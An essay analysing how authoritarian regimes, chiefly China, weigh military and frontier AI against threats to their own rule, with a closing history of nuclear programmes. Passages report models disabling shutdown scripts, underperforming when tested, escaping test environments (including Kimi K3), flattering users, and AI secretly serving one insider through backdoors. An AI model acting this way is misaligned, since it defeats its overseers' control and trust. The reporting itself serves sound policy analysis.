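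Dictators may split their armies, promote officers for loyalty or forbid large exercises to make a coup harder, a practice known as coup-proofing. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge showed that such measures make armies fight worse. Saddam Hussein relaxed some of them late in Iraq's war with Iran, and his army's performance improved. A rival force can also turn on the ruler, as Putin found when the Wagner mercenary group marched towards Moscow in June 2023.

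Autonomous weapons seem to offer rulers a strong army they need not fear, because machines have no ambitions of their own and no relatives in the crowds they are sent to suppress. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) was an early discussion of how such weapons might help authoritarian rulers stay in power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) identifies two checks that they would weaken, the risk of being overthrown for harming the army's own people and the ability of individual soldiers to refuse orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes the extreme case, in which machines loyal to one person replace the soldiers and civil servants on whom every dictator now depends. If such machines worked, an authoritarian ruler would value them more than an elected leader would, because the authoritarian has more reason to fear the army.

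But the ruler would then have to trust the people who build, update and operate the machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes how insiders or foreign hackers might capture an automated force through a hidden instruction or a backdoor. Such a cyberattack would give the attacker control of the weapons instead of just disabling them.

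Putting an army under the control of one AI system could make a coup more likely. Suppose an army has ten brigades, a coup needs at least five of them, and each has a 10 per cent chance of joining, independently of the others. The chance of a coup is about 0.16 per cent. If one system controlled all ten brigades and plotters had a 2 per cent chance of capturing it, the chance of a coup would be 2 per cent, about 12 times as high. These numbers are invented, and assuming independence understates the risk from the human army, because officers often join a coup once it seems to be winning.

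A ruler could give each force a separate AI system, just as dictators have long divided their armies. This would lose much of the advantage of intelligentised warfare, which comes from combining data from ships, aircraft, satellites and ground troops. The regimes that most fear their own officers may therefore gain the least from military AI, unless they can share data across their forces while keeping control in a few hands.

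#### What the evidence shows

Nobody has shown that fear of a coup leads governments to buy autonomous weapons. The nearest statistical studies concern armed drones, which usually have a human pilot on the ground. *Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017) found that autocracies and democracies were both more likely to develop them than regimes that mix features of the two. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), which covers a longer period, found that regime type made no significant difference from 1994 to 2010, but that non-democracies were more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones from 2011 to 2019. It attributes the change to China, which had begun to export drones and so made them easier for non-democracies to get. On this account, supply explains more than any particular demand from authoritarian states. Governments that sought international status were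 also more likely to want armed drones.

China might seem the obvious test, because Xi has removed so many generals. CSIS's *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* counts 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022 and another 65 who are missing or may have been purged. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that Xi is making it harder for the army to keep its promise to leave final authority with human commanders. The Royal Australian Air Force's summary of Lim's argument adds that China relies on AI to make up for a weakened command, while political pressure distorts the data the AI needs.

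This does not establish that Xi wants machines because he fears a coup. Wuthnow, in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, examined the dismissed officers' careers and found more evidence of an anti-corruption campaign than of a factional struggle. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA wants AI to help officers whose decisions it does not trust, but the doubts they describe are about the officers' skill rather than their loyalty. Some of the requests they found are for tools that would let the army watch people more closely, for instance by scanning thousands of social media accounts or scoring phone users for visits to gambling sites. The targets may include its own soldiers, in which case China would be using AI to supervise its troops rather than to replace them.

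Chinese military writers mostly want humans to stay in charge. An article in the PLA's newspaper called AI a "tool guided by human judgment", according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* finds that most expect humans to command at the strategic level and to exert only limited control over machines in tactical fighting. Many draw on the Maoist teaching that people decide wars. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025), a study of about 370 articles in the newspaper, also found worries about unreliable data, loss of control and accidental escalation.

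These writers could be protecting the party's control, their own jobs or the army's effectiveness, and it is unclear from their articles which matters most to them. Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* describes another worry, that AI will tell commanders what they want to hear. A ruler who adopted AI to avoid flattery from subordinates could still get it from the AI.

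### A useful weapon or a decisive one

A state can want military AI without believing that superintelligence would settle the contest between states. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which armies put to many uses, rather than to a particular weapon. Owning the best engines did not win wars by itself. In *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), a report for CSET, Andrew Lohn similarly argues that winning the AI race guarantees no military benefit unless a state knows how it would use AI to achieve victory. A government that sees AI this way would probably spend heavily on drones, sensors and training, and can accept being some months behind the frontier.

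Cyber operations are the main exception, because an attacker's model may have to outperform a defender's. Tests of Kimi K3 exposed China's weakness in this area, which gives it a military reason to want better general-purpose models. Still, an attacker whose model is half a year behind can do great damage to the many networks with outdated defenses.

A ruler who thought superintelligence would be decisive would see even a short delay as a mortal danger, since the winner might disarm everyone else before they caught up. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, this belief pushes the winner's advantage, W, towards 1. The ruler would then have a strong reason to race at the frontier, unless they also thought that losing control would be much worse than losing to the rival.

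China's leaders have not shown in public that they hold this belief. Remler notes that Xi has called technology "the main arena of international competition", but technology includes everything from chips to batteries. Some Chinese scholars write of a "battlefield singularity". Paul Scharre, an American expert on autonomous weapons, explained this to 80,000 Hours as the point where fighting becomes too fast for humans to control. He thought it might take several decades, and it would not require superintelligence.

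China's conduct supports the same conclusion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of such a race almost entirely to people associated with the United States. McFaul and Bresnick know of no Chinese government model better than those of the commercial laboratories. A leadership convinced that superintelligence would decide everything would probably concentrate its scarce chips in one project. It would also keep that project secret, so the lack of public evidence is only a limited reason to think no such project exists.

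In September 2017, Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world", and added that nobody should have a monopoly. Russia's spending never matched those words. In November 2025, he called for Russian-made language models to protect the country's sovereignty. Russia can avoid depending on foreigners without winning the AI race.

President Donald Trump has used language much like Putin's, declaring, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if this view takes hold, even if it is not racing now. Chinese leaders could feel compelled even without believing in superintelligence themselves, as long as they believed that Washington was seeking it to dominate them and might succeed.

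## How advanced AI can threaten the regime that builds it

AI that makes a country richer and better armed can also weaken its rulers. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the cost of lost control, C, covers an AI that nobody can control, but a regime could also fall in more ordinary ways. A chatbot could spread banned information, automation could put millions out of work, or a company or an ambitious general could gain too much power. Most of the evidence comes from China, which publishes detailed AI rules and whose models outsiders can test.

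### Models that say forbidden things

Censors can read a newspaper article before the public does, but a language model writes a new answer to every question. It has learned from billions of pages, many of them written where Chinese censors have no power. Unless its developer prevents this, a model may tell a student what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 or help unpaid workers write a leaflet.

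China makes developers responsible for preventing this. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) explains how they should check their models. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft this national standard, which includes these provisions:

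- Developers must reject a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".
- At least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers must avoid all 31 listed risks.
- Developers should keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which they update weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which they update monthly.
- They should also test the model on at least 500 questions that it must refuse and 500 that it must not. The second group includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot comply by making its model refuse everything about China.

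The standard is formally a recommendation, but it supports the registration that companies must complete before offering a chatbot to the public. CSET, which translated the standard, is unsure how far China can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies release new models so quickly.

Chinese models refuse far more political questions than foreign models do. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8 per cent. Some Chinese models also gave more answers that were completely wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

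Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals. But the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse or more likely to refuse in general. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the test that predated the 2023 rules, refused the least.

In a further experiment, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*) asked models to help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only whether the request named a Chinese city, an American city or an invented town. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse if the city was Beijing or Shanghai. They were also less likely to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even if the gathering would support the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern among China's human censors, who often leave criticism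 online but remove posts that could bring a crowd together.

The models also refused some requests for mild criticism that would not help anyone organise, although they could distinguish these from requests that would when asked to classify them. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies have little reason to be selective, because they risk punishment for allowing too much. Refusing mild criticism may hurt the party, since complaints help it find corrupt or incompetent local officials. The comparison between countries is weaker evidence than the test with swapped place names. The extra caution about politics was 18 percentage points greater in Chinese models than in American ones, but a gap at least that large appeared in 24 per cent of the possible reassignments of the models' nationalities.

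#### What the controls cost

Nobody has published a full measurement of how much censorship weakens Chinese models. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused about 2.5 per cent of prompts about social issues in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese, mostly on topics sensitive in China. An engineer asking for code would probably meet such refusals less often.

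Two American companies tested whether censorship had damaged the other abilities of DeepSeek's R1 model. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer censored questions, and reported that the new version reasoned about as well as the original. If censorship had greatly weakened the original's reasoning, removing it might have improved the model more. In November the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19 per cent of the time in ordinary tests, but 27 per cent when the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental effect of political training, but had not proved it.

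Neither test measures what developers lose when they reject a data source or wait for approval. Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, more than five months later in a fast-moving market. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that some officials feared too much regulation would leave China with "second-tier status". The authorities had still removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months.

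A large market has developed despite the approval system. By November 2025 companies had registered 611 generative AI services, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Beijing also loosened its 2023 rules before adopting them. The draft required AI output to be true and accurate, but the final version required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted research systems that the public could not use. This fits the Carnegie Endowment's account, in which Beijing puts growth first when it feels technologically weak and tightens ideological control when it feels strong.

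The risk that chatbots will say things a regime wants to suppress can even be a reason for it to build its own. If China had no chatbots of its own, its citizens would have a stronger motive to get around the blocks on American ones. A domestic model can also spread the government's views. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found that commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and concluded that governments now have more reason to control the media in the hope of shaping AI.

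### Workers whom AI replaces

Advanced AI could threaten a regime by causing unemployment, which is harder to censor than a chatbot. A government that bases its claim to rule on rising incomes has to worry about people who lose theirs, especially if many lose them at once in the same city. China had about 470 million urban workers in 2024. If AI eliminated 2 per cent of their jobs in one year, more than nine million people would need new ones. The government's target for 2025 was to create just over 12 million urban jobs in total, and that year's 12 million university graduates already needed most of them.

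Young people in China were struggling to find work before AI could have had much effect. Official unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023. The government then stopped publishing the figure for five months, which suggests that the subject is sensitive. A new measure, which leaves out students, stood at 18.9 per cent in August 2025. A weak property market and a growing number of graduates explain at least part of this unemployment, and the official figures do not isolate the effect of AI.

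There are also scattered complaints about AI itself. In June 2024, a taxi company in Wuhan asked the city to limit Baidu's driverless taxis because some of its drivers had quit as their earnings fell. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a Tsinghua University collection, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) name structural unemployment as a danger that China and the United States share. In an interview by the state broadcaster (央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng said that China added risks to employment when it revised its AI safety framework in 2025.

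The Chinese government wants firms to adopt AI without dismissing many people. In its AI Plus opinions, it calls for officials to assess the risks to employment and steer innovation towards fields that create jobs. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) reports that a Chinese court ruled it unlawful for a company to fire a man because AI had taken over his work. Chinese labour law allows dismissal if a major change in circumstances makes a contract impossible to carry out. If courts counted adopting AI as such a change, firms could replace staff much more easily.

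The ruling offers limited protection because Chinese courts generally do not have to follow each other's decisions, and a company can still cut its workforce by not replacing people who leave. Most of the harm would then fall on new graduates, whom the ruling does not protect because they have not yet been hired.

Mass unemployment would not necessarily bring down the Chinese Communist Party. Chinese state enterprises laid off more than 25 million workers between the mid-1990s and the early 2000s. In 2002 tens of thousands protested in the north-eastern cities of Daqing and Liaoyang, but the police jailed the protest leaders, the state paid workers some of what it owed them, and a booming economy created other jobs. A wave of AI layoffs might be more dangerous because it could affect well-educated people in Beijing and Shanghai, and because growth might no longer create enough jobs.

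In the longer run, automation could make a ruler care less about the unemployed. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a state which taxes AI profits instead of workers' wages has little incentive to give its citizens representation. Strikes would also lose their force if machines could do the strikers' jobs. But a state that relied on taxing AI profits would depend more on the companies that paid those taxes.

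### Companies as rival centres of power

A company with the best AI could influence what citizens believe, know more about them than the police do, and supply services that ministries cannot run without. This would worry the ruling party even if the company's founder did not want power, because the party tries to prevent any large organisation from becoming independent of it.

China's best-known warning to technology founders came before the chatbot boom. In October 2020 Jack Ma, who co-founded Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities halted the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant Group, which was about to raise more than $34 billion. They later fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. Ma largely disappeared from public view until February 2025, when Xi Jinping invited him to a meeting with private business leaders, including DeepSeek's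 Liang Wenfeng. By then the economy was weak and Beijing wanted entrepreneurs to invest.

Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it. The move did not stop the Chinese government from opening an investigation, barring Manus executives from leaving China, and then blocking the sale on national security grounds, as Wang describes.

Beijing had economic and military reasons to keep Manus's technology and engineers out of an American company, so the case does not prove that it feared a rival centre of power. Beijing's treatment of Ma is clearer evidence of that fear, although regulators also had reasonable concerns about Ant's lending. In both cases the government kept the technology in China while disciplining the people who controlled it. State investment in DeepSeek may also be partly a means of control.

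Chinese founders have learned to be modest. Wang contrasts American executives, who publish plans for society, with two Chinese founders. Liang rarely gives interviews, and Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree says he builds humanoid robots because they make money. This caution protects the party but may harm China's AI industry, because a founder who saw what happened to Manus might start the next company abroad, before it has staff or assets for Beijing to hold.

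### Insiders and advisers

Insiders outside the army could also use AI against a ruler. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in their 2025 report for Forethought, describe two dangers especially relevant to politics inside a regime. An AI system could seem to serve the state while secretly serving one person. Or a few people could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it to plan political strategy, write propaganda and find weaknesses in their opponents' legal or military position. The people best placed to do this are heads of state, military officers and the leaders of AI projects.

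In a party regime, the leader may be the one who carries out the coup. Suppose the general secretary controlled the only frontier AI system and used it to watch the rest of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body. The party would still rule, but the other members would lose much of their ability to resist the leader. That prospect would give the leader a reason to fund the project and the other members a reason to fear it. A dominant leader such as Xi may find it easier to ignore the other members than a general secretary in the 1990s would have.

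The report applies its analysis to autocracies, but its remedies are mainly for democracies. It recommends outside audits, openness about what AI systems can do, and access for several independent groups, so that nobody has sole control of the strongest systems. An authoritarian ruler would find these remedies hard to accept because they create the independent centres of power that the regime tries to prevent.

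No one has yet used AI to carry out a coup of this kind, and the April 2025 report described systems far more capable than any that existed then. Its argument rests mainly on how past coups worked. A few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army did not intervene, so plotters might need AI to control only part of a state's forces.

Rulers could also lose power to AI without a coup. The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks that algorithms could take over more easily in an authoritarian regime than in a democracy, and that all they still need is enough trust from the people at the top. An AI adviser might begin by summarising reports, then recommend promotions and draft orders, until the leader could no longer judge its advice. If an autocrat followed bad advice, subordinates would probably carry out the order, whereas in a democracy courts, legislators and journalists could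 still challenge it.

Harari's argument holds only if a suspicious ruler would trust a machine more than people. That is possible, since a dictator surrounded by flatterers may value an adviser with no family or career to protect. But, as with automated weapons, the dictator would have to trust whoever built it. Chinese military writers worry about AI that flatters its users, which suggests that at least some officials are aware of the problem, but it is unclear whether they could raise it with a leader who already relied on the system.

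### Loss of control and cyberattack

Chinese officials have written about AI escaping human control since at least 2024. That September, a safety framework produced under the country's internet regulator warned that future AI might copy itself, acquire outside resources and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, and in July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces how the warnings developed.

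The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) notes that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and raises the question of whether the speed and direction of progress could pass beyond what people can foresee and control. It also describes reports of the same failures that worry Western safety researchers: models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real companies' systems.

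Yet the framework makes innovation "the first priority". It is non-binding guidance, although Wen told CCTV News (央视新闻) that regulators could judge companies against it. Rules for AI agents issued in May 2026 require developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and they leave final decisions to users. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a report by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, finds that Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as powerful but governable.

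#### The two meanings of safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and official documents use it for regime security as well as accident prevention. The first of the 31 safety risks in the 2025 standard for chatbots is content that incites people to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. Framework 3.0 warns that bad training data could disturb a model's values and lead it to produce illegal information. It also counts foreign export controls on chips as a safety risk. A researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory explains in China Daily (2025) that the previous framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

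Wang concludes that ideological control is central to what Beijing means by AI safety. A Chinese official who promises safer AI may therefore be promising stricter censorship, better protection against runaway systems, or both. Beijing's concern about runaway AI can still be sincere, since a government interested only in censorship would have no reason to worry about models that cheat on tests or disable shutdown scripts. The two aims can also support each other, because a government that wants to control what models say has a strong interest in methods that make them obey.

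#### Chinese reactions to Mythos

The Straits Times reports that on 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger the country's critical information infrastructure. This was the most urgent warning from a senior Chinese official. Chen called for stronger AI security in all areas.

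Besides cutting power, a cyberattack could leak the enormous files that the party's police and censors hold on citizens, which could embarrass the government or expose its informers. In 2022 a hacker offered to sell what appeared to be a Shanghai police database with records on up to a billion people. AI that quickly finds software flaws would make such thefts easier. Xiao and colleagues add that one government could mistake a malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack by another, which could turn an accident into a military crisis.

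China could not remove the danger Mythos poses by halting its own AI programme. A halt might make the danger worse, because defenders need strong AI to find flaws before attackers do. Chen's warning is therefore a reason to build better models or to ask the Americans to stop.

Chinese models pose their own risks. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the restrictions of a British government test environment. Failures like this are more relevant to whether China should slow down, but this one happened in a test abroad, and there is no report that it harmed anyone in China.

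### A missing brake

A democratic government that races towards dangerous AI may meet resistance from voters, unions, courts and residents opposed to nearby data centres, while China's government meets much less. In a KPMG survey that Wang cites, 69 per cent of Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans.

Wang warns against taking the Chinese figure at face value, because people there have had access to only some of the arguments. Censors have removed articles that warned of China becoming an isolated "AI island" or of AI lowering the quality of creative work. After the law professor Lao Dongyan criticised surveillance and a planned national internet ID, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. People may complain about scams or lost jobs, but the state has broken up most of the independent groups that could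 turn complaints into organised pressure, and surveillance makes it riskier to form new ones.

Some of the enthusiasm is probably real. Many Chinese people have become much richer during decades of rapid technological change, and cheap AI tools are useful. A survey could not easily separate real enthusiasm from the effects of censorship, because both would produce the same answer.

The lack of public opposition in China removes one pressure to slow down, but that pressure has limited effect even where it exists. American parents have sued chatbot companies and residents have fought data centres, yet American companies still spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. Opposition does delay some projects and make them more expensive, and it can make politicians consider dangers that the industry would rather ignore. In China, a warning about frontier AI has to reach the leaders through scientists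 and officials they already trust.

#### Whether central control makes stopping easier

If China's leaders decided to stop building advanced AI, they would not need a legislative vote and would face few lawsuits. Chinese AI companies already cooperate with the government on small matters. During the national university entrance exam in June 2025, several companies disabled photo analysis in their leading chatbots to prevent students from cheating. The government can also bar executives from leaving the country, as it did with Manus executives.

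The ban on Bitcoin mining is a more realistic guide to what Beijing can enforce. In May 2021 China had over 40 per cent of the world's Bitcoin-mining power. Cambridge University estimates that its share fell to zero by July, after the government ordered miners to close, but was back above a fifth by September because miners had learned to hide. Frontier AI would be easier to police, since it takes huge data centres and only a few companies can build it. The larger risk is that provinces that had invested in those data centres would look for ways to keep them running.

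Central control makes it easier for an authoritarian state to carry out a decision to stop, but a leader who faces no opposition is less likely to make that decision. The leader could also easily reverse a halt, because no court or opposition party would demand an explanation.

### Whether danger leads to withdrawal

A regime that sees the danger AI poses to it can keep building under tighter control instead of abandoning the technology. China has chosen to do this in most of these cases.

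Suppose again that a ruler wants to maximise p × V, the chance of staying in power multiplied by the country's strength. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Choice | p | V | p × V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw from frontier AI | 0.95 | 100 | 95 |
| Build it without political controls | 0.70 | 130 | 91 |
| Build it with political controls | 0.90 | 120 | 108 |

AI without controls is so dangerous to this ruler that withdrawing would be better than building it, but building AI with controls is better still. Withdrawal becomes the best choice only if the chance of staying in power with controlled AI falls below 79 per cent (95/120), or if controls weaken the country enough to push V below about 106 (95/0.90). The small losses from controls that researchers have found so far suggest that China is not close to that point.

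A foreign rival makes withdrawal less attractive. If the rival would keep building, and its lead would cut the withdrawing ruler's chance of survival from 95 to 85 per cent, then withdrawal is worth only 85. The ruler would then accept controlled AI even if the ruler's chance of survival with it were as low as 71 per cent. This fits Beijing's reaction to Amodei's September proposal to slow frontier development worldwide. An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, and described AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

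Authoritarian governments sometimes switch off a technology that threatens them. After deadly riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, China cut most of the region's internet access for about ten months. However, the shutdown covered only one region, and the government restored access once it felt secure. China kept the internet and built a version that the government could control.

Most of the dangers above would not make a regime withdraw. A regime would withdraw only over a danger that came from its own frontier systems, because stopping development at home does not protect it from an American cyberweapon. Its leaders would also have to believe that more censorship, more loyal executives or better safeguards could not reduce the danger enough. AI-driven layoffs and chatbots that discuss Tiananmen do not meet both conditions. Loss of control might, because nobody has a reliable way to control an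 AI much more capable than its makers. The danger from insiders might too, because every safeguard against them requires the ruler to trust whoever runs that safeguard.

China's leaders would need convincing evidence of the threat while they could still act. They would probably find an incident at home more persuasive than foreign warnings, such as a Chinese model escaping from its laboratory into the party's or the army's networks, or an official using a laboratory's best model to spy on the Politburo. Even then, they might first respond by closing private laboratories and moving the work into a single state project. Fewer people could then misuse the AI, but China would still be racing, and the few people who ran the project would have more power than before.

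## What nuclear programmes show about joining and leaving

Governments have withdrawn from a dangerous military technology before. According to *Delaying Doomsday* (Mehta 2020), roughly three times as many countries have abandoned nuclear weapons, or an attempt to get them, as have kept an arsenal. Some dictators made that choice, while others built bombs even though their people suffered greatly for it. Researchers have had eighty years to study these decisions, using archives and interviews of a kind that do not yet exist for AI.

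### Which rulers want the bomb

Most early statistical studies found that democracies and dictatorships were about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2014) argue in *Making It Personal* that this comparison hid a difference among dictatorships, because personalist leaders want the bomb more than other rulers do and have fewer people to stop them. A bomb deters foreign governments from overthrowing the leader. It also adds military strength without raising the risk of a coup, because scientists, not generals with troops, run the work. Under such a leader, no party committee can object to the expense or to the sanctions that follow.

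The figures here come from Way and Weeks (2012), a draft circulated two years before publication. Way and Weeks treated each country in each year from 1946 to 2009 as one observation, and dropped a country once it had the bomb. For the years before 2000, they measured personal rule with eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces. On this measure Stalin and Mao were personalist rulers, but Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin were not. Experts disagree about when some programmes began and ended, so they used two sets of dates.

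| Share of years spent seeking nuclear weapons | Personalist regimes | All other governments |
|---|---|---|
| First set of dates | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| Second set of dates | 7.0% | 2.1% |

They then adjusted for the number of neighbouring states, military and industrial capacity, and income per head, and left out countries with very small economies. The odds that a personalist regime was seeking the bomb were about six times those of other governments with the first set of dates, and five times with the second.

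A dictator with a failing programme could inflate these figures by pursuing the bomb for decades. Way and Weeks therefore estimated the chance of starting a programme as well. In one version of the analysis, it was about two and a half times as high for personalist regimes. This result is less secure because only 15 or 17 programmes began in the period, depending on the dates used, and it is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level in some versions. Another reason for caution is that Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested 31 supposed causes of proliferation and found that few explained the historical pattern well and even fewer improved predictions.

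The political scientist Etel Solingen explains nuclear decisions by how rulers keep their supporters rather than by who can restrain them. Some rulers stay in power by delivering growth through exports and foreign investment, which sanctions would endanger. Others rely on self-sufficiency, state industries and nationalism, and lose less from isolation. In *Author’s Response*, Solingen uses this difference to explain why most East Asian governments gave up nuclear ambitions and several Middle Eastern ones did not. Taiwan and South Korea were both dictatorships with dangerous neighbours when Washington pressed them to end their nuclear programmes in the 1970s. Solingen argues that they gave way because their rulers needed foreign markets, capital and technology. North Korea pursued the bomb even though it had Chinese and Soviet protection.

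Solingen accepts that the balance of power matters more in some cases. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, centre their account on security and classify each state by the threat it faced, its strength relative to its enemies, and the protection it had from allies. Nobody can cleanly separate these explanations, because there are so few programmes to study and many personalist rulers have also had closed economies and powerful enemies.

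The three theories lead to different predictions about China today. China depends heavily on trade, which on Solingen's argument should encourage restraint, but its leader's rule is increasingly personal and it has a powerful adversary. It is expanding its arsenal quickly, which fits the other two theories better. The test is imperfect because all three theories mainly concern a state's first bomb, not the size of its later arsenal.

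### Why dictators' programmes often fail

Leaders who commit to building a nuclear weapon do not always succeed. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans counts 17 projects that had a firm commitment from a country's top leaders. All seven early projects succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later projects did, and those took about 17 years, although much of the science was no longer secret. In The Diplomat (2012), Hymans dates the change to around 1970.

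Hymans blames management for the failures. Most early projects took place in states where officials and scientists could do technical work without constant political interference, while most later ones took place under rulers who could overrule experts and promote flatterers. Wealth does not explain the difference, because the countries that failed were richer on average at the start than those that succeeded. Hymans also doubts that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) explains it, since inspections remained weak until the early 1990s. Not every unsuccessful project failed through incompetence, however, since some governments changed their minds and a war ended Iraq's project.

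Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer studied the Iraqi and Libyan programmes through documents and interviews. She found that they had too little supervision, whereas Hymans found too much interference. Saddam Hussein knew his scientists were hiding failures but had no one who could check their work, she explains in Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016). In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled much of the state. Scientists stayed away because of the commute or took second jobs, and technicians left expensive equipment in its boxes because they feared the unsteady power supply would ruin it.

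Braut-Hegghammer and Hymans also disagree about how close Iraq came to a bomb. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer (2016) thinks that Saddam would probably have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if he had not invaded Kuwait. In her view, the project progressed after Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, took it over in 1987 and bought parts abroad. According to a review from the Carnegie Endowment, Hymans thinks that Kamil's takeover held the project back, and that Iraq was nowhere near a breakthrough after spending about a billion dollars. Both could be partly right, since Kamil could have bought better equipment and still demoralised the people who used it by bullying them. They agree that a ruler who weakens the state to protect himself against rivals will find it harder to finish a complex project.

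### How Stalin and Mao joined

Stalin's Soviet Union was an exception to that rule. Way and Weeks point out that it had a personal dictator but also a large, capable bureaucracy. During the Second World War, it had a small nuclear project and spies inside the American one. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb an urgent priority and put Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, in overall charge.

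The threat had changed suddenly, because a likely rival now had a weapon that the Soviet Union lacked. Stalin pursued the bomb even though the country was in ruins and a famine began in 1946. The project received scarce materials, prison labourers to build its sites, and good housing for its leading scientists. Nobody in the party could insist on rebuilding homes first. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied an American design. Hymans credits the project's success to the scientists' control over their own technical work, which they kept even under Beria.

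The Soviet Union went on to race. It tested a thermonuclear device in 1953 and had about 40,000 warheads at its peak in the mid-1980s, far more than it needed to destroy any enemy's cities.

China joined for a similar reason but then behaved differently. According to Zhang's *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026), Mao decided to build a bomb in 1955, after American nuclear threats during the Korean War and a crisis over Taiwan. China was poor and lost Soviet help when the two governments fell out at the end of the decade, but it tested its first bomb in October 1964, three years ahead of its original schedule. Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who protected his experts from political campaigns. The project finished just before Mao's Cultural Revolution, which sent scientists to work on farms and badly disrupted China's nuclear submarine programme.

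#### A small arsenal for decades

China's leaders did not try to match the superpowers. In 1957 Premier Zhou Enlai said that China was building nuclear weapons "not in a race with the nuclear powers". The next year Mao told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could destroy a country like West Germany. By this reasoning, a few bombs that were sure to reach their targets would be enough to deter an attack.

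Zhang shows how China's choice of main enemy then shaped its nuclear force. Under a plan approved in 1965, China would aim its shortest-range new missile at the Soviet Far East and at American bases in South Korea and Taiwan, and its longest-range one at the continental United States. After border fighting in 1969, the Soviet Union became the main enemy and the programme turned towards Soviet targets. In the 1980s Chinese leaders concluded that they could reliably strike back at Soviet cities. They stopped enlarging the force and making material for bombs, although they could barely have retaliated against the United States, which was then almost an ally.

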